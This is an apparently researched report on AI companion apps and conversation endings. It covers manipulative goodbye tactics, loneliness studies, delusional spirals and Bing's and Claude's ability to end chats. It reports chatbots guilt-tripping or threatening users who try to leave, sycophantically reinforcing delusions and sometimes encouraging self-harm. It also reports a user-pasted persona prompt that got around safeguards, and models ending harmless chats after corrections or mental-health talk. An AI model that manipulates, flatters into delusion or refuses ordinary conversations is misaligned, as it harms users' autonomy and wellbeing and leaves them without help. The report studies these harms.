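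According to the paper's abstract, the tactics that extend use also raise churn intent, but FOMO, which extends use the most, is an exception. It kept people more than twice as long as emotional neglect, without a measurable loss of goodwill. A company that tracked both session length and churn would have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the FOMO teasers. Complaints and cancellations will therefore put pressure on companies to drop the cruder tactics, but not the most effective one.

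People do seem to notice some of the manipulation. Readers rated all five tactics, including FOMO, as more manipulative than the flat goodbye, but this did not make them want to leave. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting manipulation in this form. The summary of his April talk, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they suspect a manipulative motive. If so, teaching people to recognise the teaser might weaken its effect, but they would have to recognise it mid-conversation, where it looks like ordinary small talk.

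The participants rated an imaginary product and may never have used a companion app. A churn intent of 45.6 even after a polite goodbye suggests that many of them had little interest in the product from the start. Stated intentions also differ from actual churn, which only the companies can see. The experiment is better evidence of which tactics people resent than of how many users an app would lose.

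After the first experiment, a participant posted an unprompted screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, and other participants joined in. They called their chatbots "clingy" and "possessive", and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her.

### Did anyone design this?

The audit records only the apps' replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics in them come from training, developers' instructions to the model or a side effect of tuning, and whether the designers know about them. They argue that because the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, they are part of the apps' default behaviour. That is fair, but the designers may not have intended this behaviour.

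Language models learn from human writing, including many romances in which lovers beg each other to stay. A model playing a jealous boyfriend may therefore write that he grabs the user's arm, as such characters do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen, so those apps' rates partly reflect which characters their users like. The difference between PolyBuzz at 59% and Character.AI at 26.5% could come from the characters as much as from company policy.

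The audit found more cases of emotional neglect (79) than of FOMO (58). If companies had carefully tuned these replies for results, we would expect a lot of FOMO and very little neglect, which held people for the shortest time and annoyed them badly. The mix is a further hint that the replies come from a model drawing on familiar scenes rather than from careful testing.

But it doesn't rule out training as a cause. All five tactics in the experiment produced extra messages, so a reward for getting the user to write back could favour any of them. Chai doesn't fit this explanation well. In 2023 it was choosing replies that were likely to get the user to write back, yet in the audit it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave them. Chai may have changed its system by then, or choosing replies this way may lead to less manipulation at goodbye than one would expect.

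Where the clinging came from makes little difference to the person trying to leave, and a company could address it without settling that question. The researchers used a list of 60 phrases to find goodbyes in thousands of conversations. A company could use a similar list to trigger a rule that makes the next reply a short farewell. The rule would miss some goodbyes and occasionally fire by mistake.

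### What happens in longer relationships

A conversation of four exchanges can't show how a companion behaves after months of use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed conversations between vulnerable users and three chatbots. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere, while Replika consistently asked questions. The study was about distress, not goodbyes, but it shows that a chatbot's behavior can shift over weeks in ways a brief audit would miss.

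For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Their accounts include attempts to give up a companion altogether, which the experiments with Jessie could not cover.

One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but she said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again for the study several years later, the companion told her it had missed her. When another woman tried to break up with a Character.AI character who had become possessive, the chatbot threatened to kill itself if she left. A different user had created the character and based it on someone with a mental illness in a book the woman didn't know, so fiction probably explains part of what happened. The threat frightened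 her, and she said she was now scared to try another AI relationship. Her reaction fits the ratings for Companiona, where the most coercive replies were also the most likely to drive people away.

A user of an app called BIMOBIMO said that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and that she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, and she used them up much faster during an argument. She then had to pay for more, so the company earned money from the quarrels, whether or not anyone planned them.

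Chen and Hiniker call such patterns relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense. Their sample can't show how common these patterns are, because some of the 16 participants had posted publicly about their relationships and participants chose which excerpts to share. Unlike Jessie's users, though, the participants had cared about their companions, some for more than a year.

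Chat logs provide more evidence, but it is less direct. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 analysis of real conversations, found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after messages without it. Affectionate replies may hold people's attention, or people may just say affectionate things when they already intend to stay.

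Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had formed their relationships with general assistants rather than companion apps. One was a student whose companion ran on ChatGPT. When he left for school, it told him to enjoy his day and added that in the evening, "I want to hear how it all went." De Freitas and colleagues would probably have counted this as a clean goodbye, because it doesn't try to stop him from leaving. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for unhealthy patterns in AI assistants, is stricter. It counts unresolved threads that give the user a reason to return as engagement hooks, along with cliffhangers, guilt about absence and assurances that the assistant is always there. A friend might say the same thing to the student, but this kind of goodbye would also suit a company that had switched from counting minutes to counting daily visits.

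## Do long conversations harm people, or do troubled people talk longer?

A chatbot that keeps someone talking after they say goodbye goes against their wishes, whether or not it does lasting damage. The broader case for rewarding endings depends on long use leaving people worse off. Heavy chatbot users tend to report more loneliness and dependence than light users, but this has at least three possible explanations.

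Suppose a woman talks to a companion app for three hours every evening and feels lonelier than she did a year ago. The long conversations may have made her lonelier by replacing sleep and time with friends, in which case ending each one after half an hour would help her. But she may have been lonely first, and talked for so long because nobody else was around. The limit would then take away some comfort without addressing the cause. A third possibility is that the content harms her. A character that declares its love may both keep her talking and make other people seem disappointing. Half an hour of that could still hurt her, even though three hours of practising Spanish would not.

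All three explanations could be true at once, of different people or of the same person in different months.

### A trial that left time to the participants

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

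The table gives the estimated differences in final scores, on scales of four to six points, adjusted for each person's starting score. A dash means no reliable difference.

| Comparison | Random? | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
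| Personal topics, against free choice | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row is a slope, so its size can't be compared directly with the group differences above it. It is the only row that looks bad on all four measures, and the only one for a factor the researchers did not randomise. Participants chose how long to talk. Someone who went through a breakup in the second week might have talked more and ended the month lonelier because of the breakup, and adjusting for loneliness on day one doesn't remove that problem.

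The randomised rows compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the mode they were assigned also changed how long they talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. If a voice harms people by keeping them longer, holding time constant hides that harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that a design choice can lengthen use by about 40%, but it can't show whether the extra minutes hurt anyone.

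Participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants' starting points mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. On average, a person who started one point lonelier than another ended 0.88 points lonelier. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, far less than three hours every evening.

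Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) add in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so most never finished. The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million real conversations and followed about 6,000 people who had each, on some day, been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these people rarely showed signs of loneliness or dependence. In roughly the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

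Over three months, most of these users changed little, but one small group became more emotional in their conversations and another became less so. OpenAI's records don't show who had lost a job or a parent, so Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the changes.

### Changing the chatbot, or taking it away

A British trial did roughly the opposite of the OpenAI one, keeping conversation length within a narrow range and varying the chatbot's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the model's manner to one of five levels, from cold and formal to openly affectionate, by shifting its internal activity along a direction they had linked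 to seeking a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy.

The warmer settings made people more attached. Compared with people using the colder settings, they were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was nearly 6 points stronger. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, warmth had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. Emotional topics left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than politics did, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

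So at ten minutes a day, content affects attachment a good deal and health hardly at all. The more worrying result is that, by the end, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Compared with a cold version, a warm one led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used it, or one for every 11 when the topics were emotional. These users might well come back every day, which is another reason to be careful about treating return visits as a sign of value.

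*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct comparison of use with non-use. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after that group could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group also saw more people in person during the break, but their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably improve.

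This is the best evidence so far that using chatbots makes people lonelier, but it adds surprisingly little to the case against long conversations. The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical things, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations touched on relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A two-minute chatbot exchange about dinner replaces a call to a relative just as fully as a long exchange does. People who had spent more time on AI each day didn't benefit more from stopping, though those who had held their accounts longer did. If the harm comes from asking a chatbot instead of a person, a chatbot that answers quickly and ends the conversation will not prevent it.

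The size of the effect is uncertain for three reasons. Participants knew how long they would go without AI, and those in the 14-day group may have expected the break to make them more sociable. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest.

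### Relief tonight and loneliness next year

Other studies find that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), whose lead author also ran the farewell experiments, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which companions brought more relief than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, largely because people felt heard. It also covers a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without one.

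How much a companion appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. In another study in the review, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, though the peers had met briefly in person, which may explain part of the difference. A companion can therefore reduce loneliness more than an evening of videos and still be a poor substitute for a friend, and which of these it replaces will vary by user.

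People can also feel relief after each conversation and still grow lonelier over a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months, surveying them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people's social use of chatbots rose, their loneliness later rose too, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

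Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and that this use may then make them lonelier, but they call their analysis exploratory. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows which change came first, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both.

The longest follow-up of users of a dedicated companion app is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the start had no direct link to wellbeing a year later, but people who were using the app intensively at the follow-up reported lower wellbeing. According to the abstract, this was mainly explained by less time with others in person. In the detailed results, however, less time in person accounts for only about a quarter of the link, and the rest could be chance.

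The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A person who has become depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot instead. The estimated effect is also tiny, since someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through reduced contact with people. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because the heaviest users at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, and people with low wellbeing were more likely to return.

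A third possibility is that averages hide opposite effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This is also a correlation, and people with few friends have more reason to seek such support.

### What the logs of delusional spirals can show

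The most severe cases come from people who already knew something had gone wrong. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others came to believe they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The average conversation had 82 messages, but half had 14 or fewer.

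The team used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Besides the doubling in length after romantic messages, the team found that conversations continued more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

It is tempting to conclude that such declarations hold people in place, but the calculation can't show that. It predicts the logarithm of the number of messages still to come while holding constant how far through the conversation a message appears. For message number i in a conversation of N messages,

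log(N − i) = log N + log(1 − i/N)

The last term depends only on the message's relative position, i/N. With that held constant, only N, the total length, can vary. A message halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20 left to follow, and one halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200, whatever either message contains. So the finding is, in effect, that romance and claims of sentience are more common in longer conversations.

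Such messages may result from long conversations as much as cause them, and users helped set the tone. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages. The sample also includes no one who had equally long or equally romantic conversations and came to no harm, so it can't be used to tell whether the danger comes from the length or the content. Claims of sentience could plausibly cause both the length and the harm, since they appear in the long conversations and are also part of what many of these users came to believe.

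### Why safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows

Long conversations can also make ChatGPT's safeguards less reliable, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. This risk exists even if the user isn't lonely and the chatbot isn't affectionate at the start.

The likely reason is that a language model produces each reply by continuing the whole text in front of it, which consists of the developer's standing instructions followed by everything the user and the chatbot have written. In the first exchange, those instructions make up much of the text, and the situation resembles the brief, isolated exchanges that, as Kirk and colleagues point out, developers typically train on. Three hundred messages later, nearly all of the text is the conversation itself. If the chatbot has spent those messages playing a conscious being in love, the most natural continuation is to stay in that role, even when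 the user has just mentioned wanting to die.

Tests over several turns confirm that models drift, though not always towards danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which ten rounds of discussion substantially changed models' answers to questions such as a moral dilemma. But in the four-week study by Chu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 set limits more often as the weeks went by. In the logs of the 19 users, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. These figures combine early and late messages, so they show that safeguards failed but not whether longer conversations made failures more likely.

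If this mechanism is right, the length of a single session matters separately from the total time a person spends. Six 20-minute conversations would be safer than one two-hour conversation, but only if each starts without text carried over from the last. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. A memory feature that carries a persona between sessions could have a similar effect without any effort from the user.

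### Teenagers who wanted to stop

Some of the clearest descriptions of how distress and long use reinforce each other come from teenagers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so the sample shows how teenagers who worry about their use explain it, but not how common overuse is.

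Posts that gave a reason for starting mentioned distress more often than fun. Coping with stress or other difficulties came up in 39 posts and loneliness in 24, compared with 10 for creative writing and 8 for entertainment. One teenager used the app only occasionally until they became depressed, then used it every day. Other posts describe the app itself causing harm. One user talked to the characters so much that they stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in one week.

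Their accounts of stopping lend some support to the idea that unmet needs drive long use. In 18 posts, the writer used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with something else. In 15, the writer had quit and gone back, and some of these writers reinstalled the app whenever they felt low.

In 22 posts, teenagers were upset by changes to the site, and some who had lost a favourite character described something close to grief. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after the period the posts cover. Namvarpour and colleagues point to reports of confusion and distress among teenagers who lost access suddenly. They warn that forced removal can itself do harm, and recommend natural stopping points and a way to save a story before leaving. Seventeen posts came from users who had left because stricter filters made the characters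 dull, but driving people away by making a product worse doesn't give them anyone else to talk to.

The adults who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks felt a little less lonely on average, but their results are a poor guide to how a teenager would react to logging in and finding that a chatbot they confided in is gone. The adults had volunteered, knew when the break would end and mostly lost a practical tool.

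### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies randomised how long people talked, which is what a policy of shorter conversations would change. A better experiment would vary length and content independently by randomly assigning users of one companion app to four groups. The first group would keep the existing chatbot. The second would get a chatbot that ends conversations at natural stopping points, and the third would get one that never professes love or claims to be conscious but can talk for as long as the user likes. The fourth would get both changes.

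| Explanation | Effect of shorter conversations | Effect of changing only the content |
|---|---|---|
| Length causes harm | Wellbeing improves | Wellbeing improves only if people also talk less |
| Distress causes length | No improvement, and some users lose a comfort or go elsewhere | Little change in wellbeing or length |
| Certain content causes both | A small improvement, because people see less of it | Wellbeing improves and conversations become shorter on their own |

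The researchers would need to follow people for months and record their use of other apps, because someone whose AI companion ends the conversation for the night may open a different one. They would also need to test separately whether distress makes people use chatbots more. For example, they could offer some lonely users regular human company, keep the chatbot unchanged, and see whether those users spend less time on it.

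A simple comparison needs roughly 1,600 people in each group, a large but manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That is about the size of the drop in loneliness when people gave up AI. Zhao and colleagues had planned their trial to detect effects three times that size. Rare disasters are much harder to study. If one user in a thousand suffered a delusional crisis, a group of 1,600 would contain one or two cases, too few for a useful comparison.

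Only companies have enough users to study harms that rare. Meta has already run week-long A/B tests on its characters to see which versions raised engagement, and the same kind of test could run longer and include a wellbeing questionnaire. The experiment would be easier to justify than most research on harm because every participant would get either the product they already use or a milder version.

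## When should a chatbot end the conversation itself?

Few products have let the chatbot end the conversation itself. The two best-known examples are Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude, and neither company built the feature mainly to help users stop chatting.

### Bing Chat closed early and often

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot running on OpenAI's technology, to testers in February 2023. After early reports of bizarre and hostile replies, Microsoft introduced two kinds of control. One was a product rule. Microsoft said the trouble came mainly in long sessions, so it limited each session to five messages and each user to 50 a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023). After the fifth message, the chatbot started a new session so that the earlier text wouldn't confuse it.

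The other control ended conversations because of their content, and a Bloomberg reporter triggered it by accident. The reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful, then clicked a question Bing had suggested about how it felt to be a search engine. Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The reporter asked "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank responses, according to The Business Standard's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’*. Mentioning Sydney, the chatbot's internal code name, also ended the chat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*.

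*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) traces these endings to two sources. An automated classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories, could end the conversation. The model also appears to have had standing instructions to do so. Under a version of these instructions that a user posted online, the model was to stop responding when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user".

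Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often. In *Conversation Stoppers*, a post on Microsoft's forum, DaleRoss (2023) objected that asking Bing to explain the new Bing Chat feature ended the conversation and used up one of the session's few messages. That August, Windows Latest's *Bing Chat downgrade* (2023) described a new spike in closings, including one after the remark "Bard is better than you", which referred to Google's rival chatbot.

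Ensign and colleagues think the feature fired so often because Microsoft mainly used it to avoid controversial output. If so, many of these endings resulted more from the trigger serving Microsoft's interests than from a malfunction. A company worried about headlines risks much more by letting a strange chat run than by closing a harmless one, so it will set the trigger to fire early, and users will have harmless chats cut off.

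### Claude closes late and rarely

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Claude may do so when a user explicitly asks it to, or as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic directs Claude not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

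According to Ensign and colleagues' summary of the instructions Claude received with the tool, Claude must give an explicit warning before ending a conversation. If the user asked to end it, Claude must also check that they understand the ending is permanent. Claude must not end a conversation during any potential mental health crisis, which is a broader restriction than the "imminent risk" one in the public announcement.

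After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it. But they can start another immediately, and their other conversations stay open. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed conversation and continue from there. Anthropic kept this option so that people wouldn't lose long-running work.

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly out of concern for AI welfare, the possibility that a model has interests that matter morally. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users kept seeking harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic considered this ability a precaution with little downside. In the announcement, the company cites user wellbeing mainly as a reason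 for Claude to stay in a conversation.

AI welfare is a contested reason for letting a chatbot end a conversation. *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*, an essay by a consciousness researcher, objects to treating the freedom to end a chat as an AI's right, and argues that AI that seems conscious may help to trigger psychosis. One can doubt that Claude has any welfare and still want it to be able to end a chat, but the risk of psychosis matters for how the ending is worded. Bing's phrase "I prefer not to continue" suggests a chatbot with feelings, which someone who already believes they have awakened a conscious machine could take as confirmation. A notice that attributes the ending to a product rule would be safer.

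The ability to end conversations was still limited in 2026. In Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the company writes that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai. *Section 5*, which summarizes the welfare assessment of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one concern the model raised in interviews was the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

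In its announcement, Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude ends conversations, but predicts that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to make Claude end a conversation, but it "just kept chatting". That was a single attempt, but the result is consistent with a feature designed to end conversations late.

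Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, has a less drastic version. Ensign and colleagues report that the app's model can block a user for a period it chooses, with longer blocks for repeated or serious misconduct. It tends to block users permanently only for abuse or serious breaches of the app's terms.

### What models do when they are free to leave

Claude's instructions tell it to leave only as a last resort. Ensign and colleagues tested what a range of models do without that restriction, and gave them three ways to leave:

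- **A tool:** the model can call a command to switch to a new conversation.
- **A string:** the model can write a set phrase that means the same thing.
- **A prompt:** after each reply, the software inserts a question asking whether the model would like to leave, records the answer and deletes both.

The researchers told the models that their choice would not affect the current conversation, and no real user had a conversation cut short. The results therefore show what models choose when the choice has no consequences.

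The team took realistic conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, two large collections of chats between people and the models behind ChatGPT. Three small open models took over the chatbot's side and answered each of the user's messages in turn. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

Models would probably leave much less often in live use, because the earlier replies in each transcript came from another model, usually GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On a separate set of test prompts, models were up to four times as likely to leave after a reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as after one of their own. The researchers could not fully explain this. GPT-4 often gave a stock refusal that seemed to prompt other models to leave, but GPT-3.5's more varied replies had a similar effect.

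Some of the exits were misunderstandings. When a user had been asking for translations, the model sometimes treated the inserted question as the next text to translate. When a user asked for a summary and forgot to attach the document, the model could mistake the question for the document. Of 8,319 cases in which one model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose to leave a WildChat conversation, 1,852 (22%) were errors of these kinds. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only three of these errors, while letting it reason first caught 166.

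Dividing 32% by four gives 8%, and allowing for the misunderstandings lowers that to between 6% and 7%. The same steps reduce 0.28% to about 0.06%, so the corrected range is 0.06–7%. The true rates may be higher, because fourfold was the largest inflation the team found and the 22% error rate applies only to the inserted question. On a service with a million conversations a day, the corrected range would mean 600 to 70,000 endings a day.

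Leaving also differs from refusing, which turns down a request but keeps the conversation open. By the team's estimate, models left without refusing anything in up to 13% of the real conversations. The difference was clearer with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On two small Qwen models, some jailbreaks reduced refusals but raised the share of test prompts on which the models complied and still chose to leave, from at most 2% to as much as 34%. A model can also refuse and stay. When a user asked for help covering up evidence of a bomb they had placed in a crowded building, the model declined but kept talking, which the researchers attributed to the chance of talking the user out of it. A company therefore can't rely on refusal counts to decide when a conversation should end.

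The decision also can't simply be left to the model. Qwen ended conversations after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. It also left when they wrote in capital letters, discussed their mental health or complained of writer's block, citing the difficulty of such an emotional topic. Some models ended conversations about ordinary bodily functions, which the researchers warn could make people feel ashamed for asking.

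Changing the wording of the option mostly changed how often a model left, while changing the method also changed which prompts it left on. With the inserted question, even the order of the two answers could matter. A company that adds an ending feature would therefore have to test its particular combination of model, method and wording, and repeat the test after every model update.

The tool and the string both depend on standing instructions, which a model may lose track of in a long conversation. The inserted question is repeated after every reply, so it is the method most likely to work in a three-hour session. However, it is also the method that produced the misunderstandings, and it requires extra computation each time.

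### Should a chatbot hang up on a delusional spiral?

In October 2025 James O'Donnell argued in MIT Technology Review that chatbots should be able to end conversations with users caught in delusional spirals. This would be for the user's own sake, whereas Bing and Claude were designed to end conversations for other reasons.

One reason for a chatbot to end a conversation is that the user may be in a delusional spiral. In such a spiral, the user proposes an odd idea, the chatbot agrees, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. Ending the conversation interrupts this exchange even if the user is convinced and the model's safeguards have failed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious ones had been linked to at least 14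 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a research assistant who graded conversations with GPT-5 noted that it sometimes distinguished what was possible from what was "insane" but kept entertaining the user's ideas when it "could have sort of shut the conversations down".

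Other graders in that audit saw GPT-5 calm users' more delusional impulses and avoid claiming to be conscious, while GPT-4o told one user to "stay with me". So a chatbot can sometimes help by disagreeing with the user, which it can't do after ending the conversation. Ending it makes the most sense when the chatbot has become part of the delusion and can no longer be trusted to disagree.

The most serious objection is that the user will feel abandoned. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, trying to make sense of a chatbot that might have lied, wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may feel rejected when it ends the conversation. Teenagers' distress at losing favourite characters on Character.AI suggests this risk is real. A user who thinks the company is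 suppressing a discovery may also take the ending as proof of the suppression.

Ending a conversation can also cut off a safe outlet. Some people tell a chatbot things they are not ready to tell anyone else, and at two in the morning they may have no other outlet. This objection carries less weight in a spiral than in ordinary loneliness, because in a spiral the outlet is making the problem worse. But it does mean that a chatbot shouldn't end a conversation just because it is long, strange or emotional.

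False alarms are a bigger obstacle than they may seem because spirals are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a spiral, and a detector catches 90% of spirals but wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 spirals and flag about 10,000 others, many of them probably with novelists, role-players and people who have an unusual but harmless theory. If the chatbot ended every flagged conversation, fewer than 1% of those it ended would be spirals. For about half to be spirals, the detector could wrongly flag only one ordinary conversation in 10,000.

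Another objection is that ending the conversation is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to hold strange beliefs and to spend an evening discussing them. The usual argument that people can weigh the evidence for themselves assumes that the evidence is fair. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot inclined to agree can draw even a perfectly rational user into a delusional spiral. This weakens the objection in the case of spirals, but the company's reason for intervening should be that its own product is giving biased answers, not that it finds the user's belief absurd.

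The last objection, that ending a chat is pointless because the user can open a new one, is only partly right. A new chat drops the long history that can weaken a chatbot's safeguards, unless a pasted persona or a memory feature carries it over. The benefit also disappears if the product lets users edit earlier messages after the chat ends, as Claude does, because the new branch keeps everything before the edited message. That option helps someone who could lose a week's work, but for someone in a spiral it would preserve most of the history that ending the chat was meant to remove.

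### A hard stop or a spoken close?

A chatbot can also end a conversation with an ordinary reply that sums it up and suggests stopping, while leaving the user free to answer. For example, after a user has spent a long night discussing a theory of faster-than-light travel, the chatbot might write that it had agreed too readily, that nothing in the conversation had tested the theory, and that a physicist could say whether the central equation holds. It could then suggest stopping there and getting some sleep.

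A company can compare the two kinds of ending by asking how sure it must be before using each. Let p be the probability that a flagged conversation is really a spiral, B the benefit of ending a real one and C the cost of ending an ordinary one. Ending is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a hard stop has a benefit (B) of 9 for a user in a spiral and does harm of 1 to an ordinary user. The company should then use it only when p is above 10%, far higher than the imaginary detector's 0.9%. A spoken close might do a third as much good, but if its harm to an ordinary user is only 0.01, it is worth using whenever p is above about 0.3%, which the same detector achieves. These values are invented, and if hanging up makes a spiral worse, B is negative and no detector can justify a hard stop.

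In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models available in July 2026 and found that they already use both kinds of language. The researchers ran 48 conversations with each model, in which a scripted user made a harmless request, such as help with code, then moved from frustration to insults and sustained abuse over five messages. They looked only at the text of the replies, so a model could announce an ending but not enforce one.

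The table shows how four of the models replied to the fifth message. An unconditional end means the model said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. Stepping back means it paused or withdrew without closing the conversation for good.

| Model | Announced an unconditional end | Stepped back | Did some work on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 48 | 11 of 48 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
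| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | – | 44 of 48 |

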